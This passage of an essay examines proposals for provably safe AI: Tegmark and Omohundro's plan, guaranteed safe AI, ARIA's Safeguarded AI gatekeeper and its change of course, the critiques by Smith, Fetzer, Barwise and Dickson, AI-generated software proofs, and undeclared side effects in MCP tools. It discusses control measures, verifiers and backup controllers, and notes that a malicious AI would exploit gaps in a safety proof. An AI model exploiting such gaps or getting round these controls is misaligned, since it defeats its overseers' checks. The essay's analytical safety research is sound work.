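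The list-checking machine is a policy gate built into a physical device. It needs no model of disease, but it needs effect exclusivity, because its rule is useless if someone can drive the pumps directly. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about the physical device. Their open problems include the theory needed for those proofs, trustworthy sensors, and proofs that a device would detect every physically possible form of tampering.

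### The argument that there is no other way

The paper's subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human ability in every area). The argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation those axioms allow. So if a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow a situation in which it fails. A sufficiently powerful AI system may find that situation, and a malicious one would exploit it.

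If axioms describe a finite computer completely, and it is impossible to prove from them that the computer stays in its safe states, then some sequence of inputs takes it into an unsafe one. Any list of axioms about a biology laboratory, however, leaves things out. The axioms might therefore permit an unsafe situation that could not occur in the real laboratory, in which case the missing proof shows only that the axioms were too weak.

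The theorem also concerns whether a proof exists, and a system could be safe without anybody having found it. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that proofs about laboratories are available.

Their forecast about mathematics has held up better. They expected AI to make proofs easy to find, and they noted that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one. Two years later, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that language models could write verified programs from a formal specification in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The models were given the specifications, so these figures don't measure whether AI can write the right one.

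Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the most powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, a network would learn a skill, and other AI tools would extract it as ordinary code. In an earlier talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success in which a program extracted the method for adding binary numbers from a trained network, rewrote it in Python and used Dafny to prove it correct for all numbers. This was an easy test because people already had code for addition.

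### What each paper promises

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, given an adequate world model and specification, a verifier can bound the probability that an AI system violates the specification. The bound is only as reliable as the model. The AI system can be a neural network but does not have to be. They write that their approach may be necessary for high-stakes systems, but they acknowledge that there may be other ways to get a guarantee, and they recommend funding it alongside testing and other methods.

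Tegmark and Omohundro promise that machines will be physically unable to act without a proof of compliance, however intelligent the AI system is. They present this as the only guaranteed solution. They think rules about passwords and access would already bring large benefits, so people don't have to define harm to humans first.

An objection to one proposal may therefore not apply to the other. Doubts about modelling human biology, for example, don't affect the list-checking synthesiser. The critic Andrew Dickson has raised doubts about proofs for physical devices. These matter most to a scheme that relies on hardware nobody can subvert, because a system with a one-in-10,000 bound on harm could include some hardware failures in the bound.

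### ARIA's gatekeeper

The largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds high-risk research. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. The original plan, in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to use powerful AI models to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand the consequences of another system's actions and keep it within agreed limits.

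The work would go through three stages:

1. AI models help experts to write a world model and a safety specification, and people review every change, as programmers review each other's code.
2. A training process produces a controller that is simple enough to verify. When the verifier finds a case in which the controller fails, the case becomes training material.
3. An AI system searches for a proof that, from every plausible starting condition, the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit. A small, verified program checks the proof, and only then does the controller go into use.

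Dalrymple gave an example of a specification. Slightly simplified, it reads:

P(some person v is harmed if the AI acts, and v is not harmed if the AI does nothing) < 1/10,000

Both halves of the comparison use the same weather, equipment faults and other unknowns, so a patient whom a power cut would have hurt anyway does not count against the AI system running the grid. The formula relies on the world model to define "harmed", and most of the difficulty is in writing that definition.

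The plan also included a way to keep a controller safe without verifying all of it. Before each action, a fast verifier has to show that a backup controller could return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over immediately. This is safe because the check on the previous action already showed that the backup could recover from the current state.

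Dalrymple chose test areas where the science was well understood, small changes in the starting conditions would not swamp the predictions, and there was an existing method to beat. Electricity grids, supply chains and mobile phone networks were candidates. Success in these areas would have been useful but weak evidence about an agent that persuades people, because persuasion meets none of the three conditions very well.

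Each part of the programme was meant to address a different objection from sceptics. The tooling part was meant to show that safety in the real world can be formally specified, the machine-learning part that a provably safe system could compete with an ordinary one, and the applications part that people would use such a system.

Dalrymple also hoped for a worldwide scientific consensus that powerful AI should operate only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In a simple game-theory model, rival countries and companies might agree to this if making the world safe against rogue AI took less than 15 years and the restricted systems meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted ones.

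ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded theory projects, mostly on mathematical languages for writing world models and specifications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 ARIA funded nine teams to work on applications. ARIA reserved another £18 million for a non-profit organisation that would do the machine learning.

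### The change of course

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the skills the gatekeeper needed without a special project. When he told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA stopped it and moved the money to the tooling part of the programme.

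ARIA later dropped the next round of applications in physical systems such as power grids, but let the existing projects finish. The programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but they since had. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service, and that demonstration is much less useful if the chat service is already open to everyone.

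Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the beginning, took over as director. Ammann's new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann gives this as a judgement, without arguing for it at length. It fits the original game-theory model, in which agreement depended on how long everyone would have to hold back. When progress is fast, holding back means giving up more, so fewer parties would probably accept a route that might take 15 years than would have in 2024.

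The change is evidence against the political plan, but it is little evidence about whether gatekeepers can work, because ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work and the physical applications before they could test the idea. Nobody tried and failed to train a verified controller for a power grid under the programme's machine-learning award. Dalrymple's reason for stopping was optimistic, if anything, since he expected ordinary AI progress to supply the missing skills.

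The programme still hasn't answered the sceptics it set out to answer, though. The new plan keeps the original kind of specification, including the comparison with an AI that does nothing, and Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. There is little time for this because the programme ends in late 2027.

### Cybersecurity first

Ammann's plan begins with software security. Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, and ARIA wants to know how far AI can reduce that effort.

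The teams work in eight-week cycles: they build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent team tries to break it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA arranged the attacks because it accepts that a specification may be incomplete, the assumed attacker may be too weak, and the trusted base may fail in use. A successful attack on a component with a valid proof would show which of these had gone wrong, so the exercise tests the gap between proofs and consequences better than most of what the field has produced.

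ARIA restricts the work to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. This excludes social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The world model they require is fairly small because it consists mainly of code and the hardware that runs it.

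The new projects exclude three of the four ways the verified email tool could fail. The hidden copy in the tool's code came from a compromised supplier, the forged invoice is social engineering, and a mailing list with outside members is arguably a misconfiguration. Only the leak through web addresses looks like a problem the new projects would address. At least for now, the programme has moved much closer to verifying boundaries and further from verifying how an action affects the employee in accounts.

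ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first were due to start in September 2026 and, if on schedule, would have completed one cycle by the end of October. ARIA's programme page describes the projects' aims but doesn't list any verified components from them yet.

The same page reports more progress from one of the older applications projects, which studies the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes, and picked out the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test them. The page does not report the demonstration that Dalrymple's original plan called for, in which an AI system would beat existing methods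 on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow area, in a setting worth billions of pounds.

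## The case that proofs cover symbols and not the world

The cybersecurity projects that ARIA now funds deal with code and the machines that run it. Critics of formal verification have argued since the 1980s that proofs cannot extend much beyond these. They argue that a proof connects one piece of mathematics with another, so it cannot cover something that isn't mathematical, such as an employee in accounts. Most of these critics value proofs about software and object only to larger promises, though the philosopher James Fetzer thought that proofs could not cover even a running program.

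### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the warning because the system was new, relations with the Soviet Union were not especially tense, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

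In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) told this story to a symposium on accidental nuclear war and argued that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers of a computer system begin with a model, a simplified description of the part of the world the system will deal with, and write both the specification and the program in its terms. If the model leaves out the moon, so do the specification and the program, and the proof can succeed without anyone thinking of the moon.

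Smith drew the arrangement as three boxes in a row:

program — model — world

Logicians have a precise theory of the link between program and model. Smith said nobody had a theory of the link between model and world, which is where systems often fail. A model has to leave things out, or it would be as unmanageable as the world. But an action takes place in the whole world, including the parts the model omits. Some traffic lights detect cars by their metal and so miss bicycles. Smith once saw the cross-light turn green when a tractor was only halfway across the junction, because the tractor moved more slowly than the traffic model allowed for. In Jackson's notation, program verification establishes S, but no proof establishes W.

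Smith wanted computer scientists to stop calling these results proofs of correctness. He preferred *relative consistency*, since they show only that two formal descriptions agree. One of his examples is a program that factors a number C, with the specification

A × B = C

Given 14, the program may answer 1 and 14. Its author meant to rule out 1 but forgot to write that down. If the author adds a rule that neither number can be 1, the program may answer −1 and −14.

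One test is enough to expose a mistake like this in arithmetic, but the list of things to rule out for a physical product has no obvious end. A contract for a refrigerator might fix its temperature, power, cost and volume, and the supplier could still deliver one that flings projectiles when the door opens. A specification may also be too strict. If a customer puts a working toaster inside, the refrigerator will no longer stay between 3 and 6 degrees, but nobody would call it defective.

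Smith thought proofs had some use, because trying to write one forces designers to set out their model, which often reveals bugs. He also thought some parts of the world were much easier to model than others. Warehouse stock and flight paths are fairly regular, but negotiations and anything else that depends on human intentions are not. For the email agent, this means the recipient's address is easy to model but their reaction is hard.

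Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because programmers build simulations from the same kind of model. Smith put more trust in experience. People accept most programs because they have worked for a long time in actual use, where some failures along the way could be tolerated. A company can get that experience with an agent that writes to staff about invoices, but nobody can safely get it with a system that launches missiles. Smith therefore suggested that treaties might slow such weapons down.

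The software-safety specialist Nancy Leveson later made the same case in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, writing that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If so, a proof that a program meets its specification addresses a rarer cause of accidents.

### Fetzer and the running program

Fetzer went further than Smith. In *Program verification* (1988), he separated algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause physical events in a machine. He argued that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, but that knowledge of a causal system depends on observation and so is always uncertain. He concluded that program verification was "not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance. He was arguing against Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, who had claimed that a person could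 in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone.

The article drew a large and angry response, which the logician Jon Barwise reviewed in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* in 1989. Bevier and two colleagues admitted that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but they thought the difference too small to matter. They pointed out that anyone who denies all connection between the two must also give up on physics. They saw verification as a physical science that makes very accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell saw a proof as a kind of evidence that rules out certain errors, although nobody can prove that a program will run correctly.

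Barwise traced much of the quarrel to what he called the Fallacy of Identification, the habit of confusing a thing with a mathematical model of it. A theorem about a computer is really about a model of the computer, and it corresponds to a fact about the machine if the model fits. Usually nobody can prove that the model fits, but experience can give good reason to believe it does, as in the rest of applied mathematics. Models of computers are better than most because people built the computers and understand them.

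The mathematician Richard Dudley then wrote in to complain that Barwise's quotation from Hoare had dropped the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings of a running program or a mathematical object that represents them, and computer scientists used it both ways.

Later writers have mostly tried to show that Fetzer claimed too much. Peter Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, argues that if a specification is a statement that is true whatever happens, logic alone proves that any real program on any real machine satisfies it. This refutes the claim that such a proof is impossible, though the proof would have no practical use. Reiner Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, proposes avoiding the confusion by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for the thing that sends signals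 through a device. Fetzer wrote in an online exchange that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which is close to Barwise's position.

Little then remains in dispute about computers. Lawrence Paulson (2025) observes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that programmers rarely plan for compiler errors or melted components. Somebody has to deal with the assumptions that the compiler is correct and the hardware works, but not necessarily by formal proof. For a melted component, a spare machine may be enough.

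Barwise was much more worried about the computer's surroundings. A *computer system* is correct only if it carries out the intended task in the real world, and proving that requires a model of the environment, including the user's beliefs, desires and skill with a mouse. Compared with modeling the environment, Barwise wrote, "modeling the computer, or the solar system, is a piece of cake". For the email agent, Fetzer's doubt amounts to the tiny chance that a faulty chip garbles an address, while Smith and Barwise's doubt includes the case of the colleague who pays the fraudster.

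### What the Mars proof covered

In 2024 Andrew Dickson applied these doubts to guaranteed safe AI and to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for provably compliant machines. One of his main examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the physical process of landing or a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming faults account for roughly 20% of the risk, according to one analysis that Dickson cites. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

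Dickson argues that five limits constrain what proofs can do for AI safety in the near term. The most general is that people will get no strong guarantees about the physical world, only guarantees about rough approximations of it over short periods. Driverless cars are a fair test because lives depend on them and companies have spent heavily on verifying them, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers do estimate how often a bridge or a drone will fail, but Dickson says these estimates are not guarantees. He adds that proofs about drones or DNA synthesisers would be so valuable that somebody would already have produced one if it were practical.

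Part of the disagreement is over the word "guarantee". Dalrymple and colleagues use it to include a proven upper bound on the probability of harm, relative to a world model. Dickson reads them as promising failure rates of zero, which is only the strongest form of their proposal. His worry about approximation also applies to the weaker form, because a bound of one in 10,000 could be wrong if the world model is wrong.

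Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's particular points but drew different conclusions. He replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together give a complete theory of everyday physics, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Others in the discussion doubted that the engineering models connect to the fundamental theory. Engineers make different approximations for optical fibres and for friction, and they fill the gaps with measurements. According to one participant, someone who knew only the fundamental theory would have no idea how water freezes under high pressure. Another was confident that a computer with unlimited power could calculate water's ordinary freezing point from that theory. No such computer exists, so an actual world model would still depend on measured approximations, much as Dickson says.

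Omohundro's better reply is that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. This can work for some human arrangements as well as for machines. A company could set up its payment software so that no money goes to a new account until a second employee has recorded a call to the supplier. The company would then depend less on its employees' habits, although the second employee could still call the number on the forged invoice. The approach doesn't work for the human immune system, which nobody can redesign to be easy to verify.

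### Threats that are hard to model

Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to people, he says, a computer would have to simulate a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in a single, very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The effects of a chatbot's answer may be even harder to model, because a reader might post it online, work it into a speech or email it to a stranger. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

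A perfect model would also need data about the world's initial state, and Dickson expects those data to be unavailable for most threats. A Google team spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map was 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

One reader objected that Dickson had attacked broader claims than the proposals made, and had treated two different proposals as the same. A DNA synthesiser, for example, can refuse to make a list of known pathogens without simulating the human body. The objection is partly right, because Dickson's argument does not apply to a machine that only checks a list. But both papers also discuss the harder task of proving things about a molecule's effect on people, so he did not invent it.

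The demand for complete data is also too strong. A proof can start from a range of conditions, as Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA required. A model of the accounts department can use the share of false invoices that staff catch, without describing their neurons. However, a wide range may produce a bound too weak to use.

Another participant asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. He answered that he was concerned with infrastructure. He wants proofs that a specified kind of attacker cannot break a specified rule, for instance by extracting a cryptographic key. This is much less ambitious than modelling everyone who might read a chatbot's answer.

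Even in a world made entirely of software, some proofs look out of reach. A programmer in the same discussion pointed out that proving a program withstands attack is very different from proving that it threatens nothing else. A series of requests that looks innocent could trigger an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database server. To rule this out, the checker would need the code of every system the program might contact. The same is true for an agent that can reach the web, although its developers can shorten the list of systems by restricting where it connects.

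### Matching the proof to the machine

Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesiser with a valid proof that it cannot make smallpox. Dickson asks how the buyer would know that the proof applies to the machine on the bench. A manufacturing defect or hidden backdoor may make the circuits differ from the design. An inspector would need the full design and enough time to take the machine apart, and that access creates its own security risks. Someone using a chatbot on a company's server cannot inspect anything.

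Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for proofs that any party could audit with little trust in the others. Dickson expects that guarantees about physical systems will instead require intensive, continuous inspections, and doubts that the leading AI companies would agree to such inspections.

The problem is easier for software that people run themselves, because they can compare a file's cryptographic fingerprint with that of the verified version. For hardware, supporters of provable safety propose sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. The owner could tell from an erased key that someone had opened the device, but someone would still have to inspect the device at least once beforehand to check that the factory had built it as designed.

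### Moving the problem into the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a program-testing library with about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio, but he objects to what people claim for it.

Even a small AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, despite the claim that researchers could verify them. The tools also can't treat the parameters as exact real numbers, because computers round, and rounding errors cause faults in machine learning. Moon and Varshney avoid these problems by not proving anything about the model.

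Hatfield-Dodds's criticism of guaranteed safe AI is harder to avoid. Someone who proves that a system is safe according to a world model still has to convince everyone else that the model matches the world. He says of this difficulty that "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would. He is scathing about proofs that DNA is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

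Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This answer is sound but incomplete. If the email company writes down that staff catch 95% of false bank details, an auditor can send some false details and count how many the staff catch. The auditor would have much less to check if the company had only a general belief that its staff are careful.

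People can state assumptions without a formal proof, as they do in a good threat model. Formality adds the most when the assumptions interact in ways nobody can follow by hand, as with overlapping network rules. If the result depends mostly on one doubtful number, a proof adds little and may lead people to trust that number more than they should. Reviewers can also miss a bad assumption in a model that is thousands of lines long.

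Hatfield-Dodds also considers the idea that AI should write verified software for people to use in place of general-purpose AI. He broadly favours the software but doubts that it can replace the AI, because explicit programs won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Anyone can also turn an advisory tool into an agent with a simple loop that queries it for the best next action, carries that action out and repeats.

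### AI-written proofs in 2026

Dickson also argued that help from AI will come too late. He granted that AI would probably speed up the proving, but he thought the greatest difficulties arise earlier, in modelling and specification, where human experts had already spent millions of hours. AI as capable as a human expert would only add to their number, so he expected major help to arrive with superintelligence, if at all. Omohundro was more hopeful and cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

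Omohundro's forecast about proving has held up well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzz testing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs and checking for crashes.

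The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into specifications automatically, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A fuzz test runs part of a library on some particular input. The specification covers all inputs up to a certain size:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on x

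A normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees hold within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for the proof checker Rocq, or around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. OpenNET adds that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

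In November, Google DeepMind announced similar work on the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app, Google Messages and WhatsApp. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe how an AI agent writes the specification in Lean with human guidance, and other agents then search for proofs on their own. Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification. The agents proved, among other things, that an attacker who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs apply to Signal's unmodified code, down to the machine instructions.

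The technical report gives the total as about 6.5 million lines of proof, while *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a looser figure of more than three million. The project took four weeks, according to the WIRED article that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, while the seL4 proof took many person-years. The two projects are too different for an exact comparison, but the saving in human labour is clearly very large.

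DeepMind's researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they examined. When they ran the system on older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not meet the specification. This is good evidence that the specification can catch mistakes, at least of the kinds people had already found.

These projects undercut two older objections. In 1985 Smith could say that verification worked for programs of a few hundred lines at most. In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs were too long and boring for anyone to check, so they would never get the scrutiny mathematicians give each other's work. Barwise thought automated checking might help, and it has, because a small program can check 6.5 million lines of proof without anyone having to read them.

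The projects also weaken Dickson's argument that a practical proof would already exist if one were feasible. Proofs about widely used libraries were valuable for decades before anyone produced them on this scale, and the main obstacle was cost. Proofs about drones and DNA synthesisers may face other obstacles, but their absence is weaker evidence of infeasibility than it seemed in 2024.

### Whether modelling has become easier too

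People still have to review the trusted part of the Signal work, which Chaudhuri and colleagues put at about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. That is nearly three times the length of the seL4 code that took so long to verify. An error in the trusted part could make the conclusion useless even if every proof is valid.

Other teams divide the work in a similar way. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes agents writing the proofs for a Windows cryptographic library while people concentrate on reviewing the formal versions of the published standards and the main properties. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the trusted definitions were harder to write than the proofs. Claude could work on proofs with little supervision because Lean rejects incorrect proofs. Succinct's staff reviewed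 the theorem statements by comparing each one by eye with its English version. Tolmach and Klaus see a general shift in the bottleneck from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions.

AI has also made some of the modelling easier. Automatic conversion of fuzz tests saved Anthropic's researchers from writing 239 specifications by hand. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Malte Leip, 2026) describes a framework that the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 are building, with frontier AI models and expert guidance, for proofs about programs on x86 processors. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Anthropic's proofs don't cover the code on an x86 laptop, which runs a different compiled version of each library from the one Claude verified.

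In all these projects, the modellers had something definite to work from. Chip makers publish manuals, and engineers can run the same instructions on a real chip and compare the results. Cryptographers have written standards to follow. The fuzz tests already existed, and the requirement "does not crash" suits almost any library, though an image decoder could meet it and still produce the wrong picture.

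The results are correspondingly narrow. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the Signal proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. They would not help a user who sends a secret to the wrong contact. Alperen Keles is optimistic about the field, but he writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that news of a formally verified system still doesn't fill him with confidence, because people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

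Dickson's fourth limit has therefore held for some subjects and failed for others. AI began giving major help with proofs about software, and with models of processors and operating systems, well before superintelligence. None of the 2026 projects tried to model a disease, a crowd or an office, so they give little reason to think those models have become easier to build. An AI system could certainly draft a model of how accounts staff respond to emails, but the company would have to watch its staff, perhaps for months, to find out whether the model was any good, whereas Lean can reject a bad proof in seconds.

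## Whether every effect passes through the declared interface

A proof about an agent's boundary covers the agent's real effects only if every effect passes through the declared interface. No proof checker can establish this assumption, called effect exclusivity. The email tool that copied messages to a stranger violated it because of one added line of code. One bad tool doesn't show how often the assumption fails, but some better evidence is now available.

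### Four hints about a tool's behaviour

Tool developers have had a standard way to declare effects since March 2025, when the Model Context Protocol added four true-or-false annotations:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if the developer leaves it out | What client software might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the request for confirmation |
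| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Try again after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Treat the result as possibly hostile |

If a developer leaves out a tool's annotations, the client should by default expect the tool to change things, perhaps destructively, and to reach the outside world. Many developers do leave them out, and some clients don't follow these cautious defaults.

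The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol explain on its blog that they call the annotations hints because a server's operator can declare a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. When the idea first came up for review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. The maintainers compromised by keeping the annotations, requiring clients to distrust them by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. To guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, they recommend network controls or a sandbox.

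Even accurate hints would be too coarse to distinguish the email tool from the version that copies each message to a stranger. For both, the correct values for `send_email` are false for read-only, false for destructive, false for idempotent and true for open-world, because sending a message changes something, destroys nothing, has a further effect if repeated, and reaches outside parties. The maintainers also point out that "external" can mean outside the company's network or outside the local machine, depending on where the server runs.

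### How often descriptions and code disagree

Most of what a model knows about a tool comes from its description in ordinary language. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared such descriptions with the code behind them. They write Ψ_claim for the set of effects that the description discloses and Ψ_act for the set of effects that the code produces. A tool has an undeclared side effect if

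Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

which means that the code has at least one effect missing from the description. A tool may declare more effects than it has. This is sensible for safety, since a policy based on too long a list of effects is at worst stricter than it needs to be. The rule for a tool's main function is different. There the claim and the code have to match exactly, so a tool that advertises a feature it lacks also counts as inconsistent.

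The undeclared effects come in three kinds: lasting changes to the system, leaks of sensitive data to outside recipients, and use of resources above some threshold. The paper gives the example of a weather tool that returns the forecast but also saves the city in the user's history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. All of this can be innocent, since a developer may have added the history to improve recommendations and never updated the tool's description.

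Shi and colleagues wrote a program called DCIChecker to look for such cases on a large scale. It finds each tool's description and main function in the source code, follows the function's calls through the rest of the project to a depth of three, and notes any sensitive operations, such as network requests. It then has a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the description with the code twice, once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, DCIChecker prompts the model again to weigh the reasons for each.

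When Shi and colleagues asked the model only whether real tools were consistent, it missed more than half of the inconsistent ones. Asked instead only whether the tools were inconsistent, it found all the inconsistent ones, but about a fifth of its reports of inconsistency were wrong.

DCIChecker was run on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 to check. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of them (11.2%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Three quarters of the flagged tools had a mismatch in their main function, most often an advertised feature that did not exist. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in the other quarter, about 470 tools, or just under 3% of those checked. The true number of tools with undeclared side effects is probably higher, because a tool with both problems was counted only once.

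In one case, a tool that was supposed to convert PDF files on the user's own computer uploaded them to an outside service. An "echo" tool, which should only have repeated a message, added a secret key to its reply. A trading tool was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting an order, but its code submitted the order without asking.

Shi and colleagues checked 400 of DCIChecker's verdicts by hand. Of the 200 tools it had flagged as inconsistent, 8 were consistent, and of the 200 it had passed, 5 were inconsistent. The researchers calculate that it catches 97% of inconsistent tools. But half the tools in that sample were flagged, while in the full set DCIChecker passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. At the same error rates, it would have missed around 380 inconsistent tools in the full set and raised around 75 false alarms. It would then have caught about 83%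 of inconsistent tools, and the true rate of inconsistency would be about 13%. This estimate rests on only five misses, but it suggests that the published rate of inconsistency is, if anything, too low.

A company that picked ten tools at random from this collection would have about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one with an undeclared side effect. It could lower that chance by choosing servers carefully, because 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools. Ordinary security scanners would help less, since the best of the four that Shi and colleagues tried flagged 50 of the 197 confirmed cases. That comparison favours DCIChecker, though, because it had originally picked out nearly all of those cases.

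Not every undeclared effect matters to a proof. If the company's policy doesn't mention weather queries, the analytics report breaks no rule. The PDF converter is more serious, because a developer who read its description might reasonably let an agent use it on confidential files. A sandbox without network access would stop the upload. It would help less with the email tool, which needs a connection to a mail service and can send the hidden copy through it.

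Shi and colleagues want tool registries to require evidence, before publishing a tool, that its description matches its code. Registries would have to repeat the check for every update, since the leak in postmark-mcp came in an update.

### Bugs at the edge of verified programs

A company could also verify the tools' code, so that it would rely on a proof instead of trusting the tools' descriptions. The record of earlier verified software suggests some of what would still go wrong.

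*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found by reading and testing the code, in three verified systems that spread work across many computers. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results, and some invalidated the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to provide.

All the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, or the thin layer of code that connects a verified program to the operating system. The paper's abstract mentions this only briefly. When engineers discussed the paper on a mailing list, Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted a fuller passage to correct the impression that the proofs had failed. Fonseca and colleagues had spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols themselves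 and found none, although they knew of many such bugs in unverified systems. In the same thread, Jones (2017) objected that a fair test would compare verification with other techniques given the same resources. That is a good objection when deciding how to spend a budget, but it doesn't affect the finding about where the bugs were.

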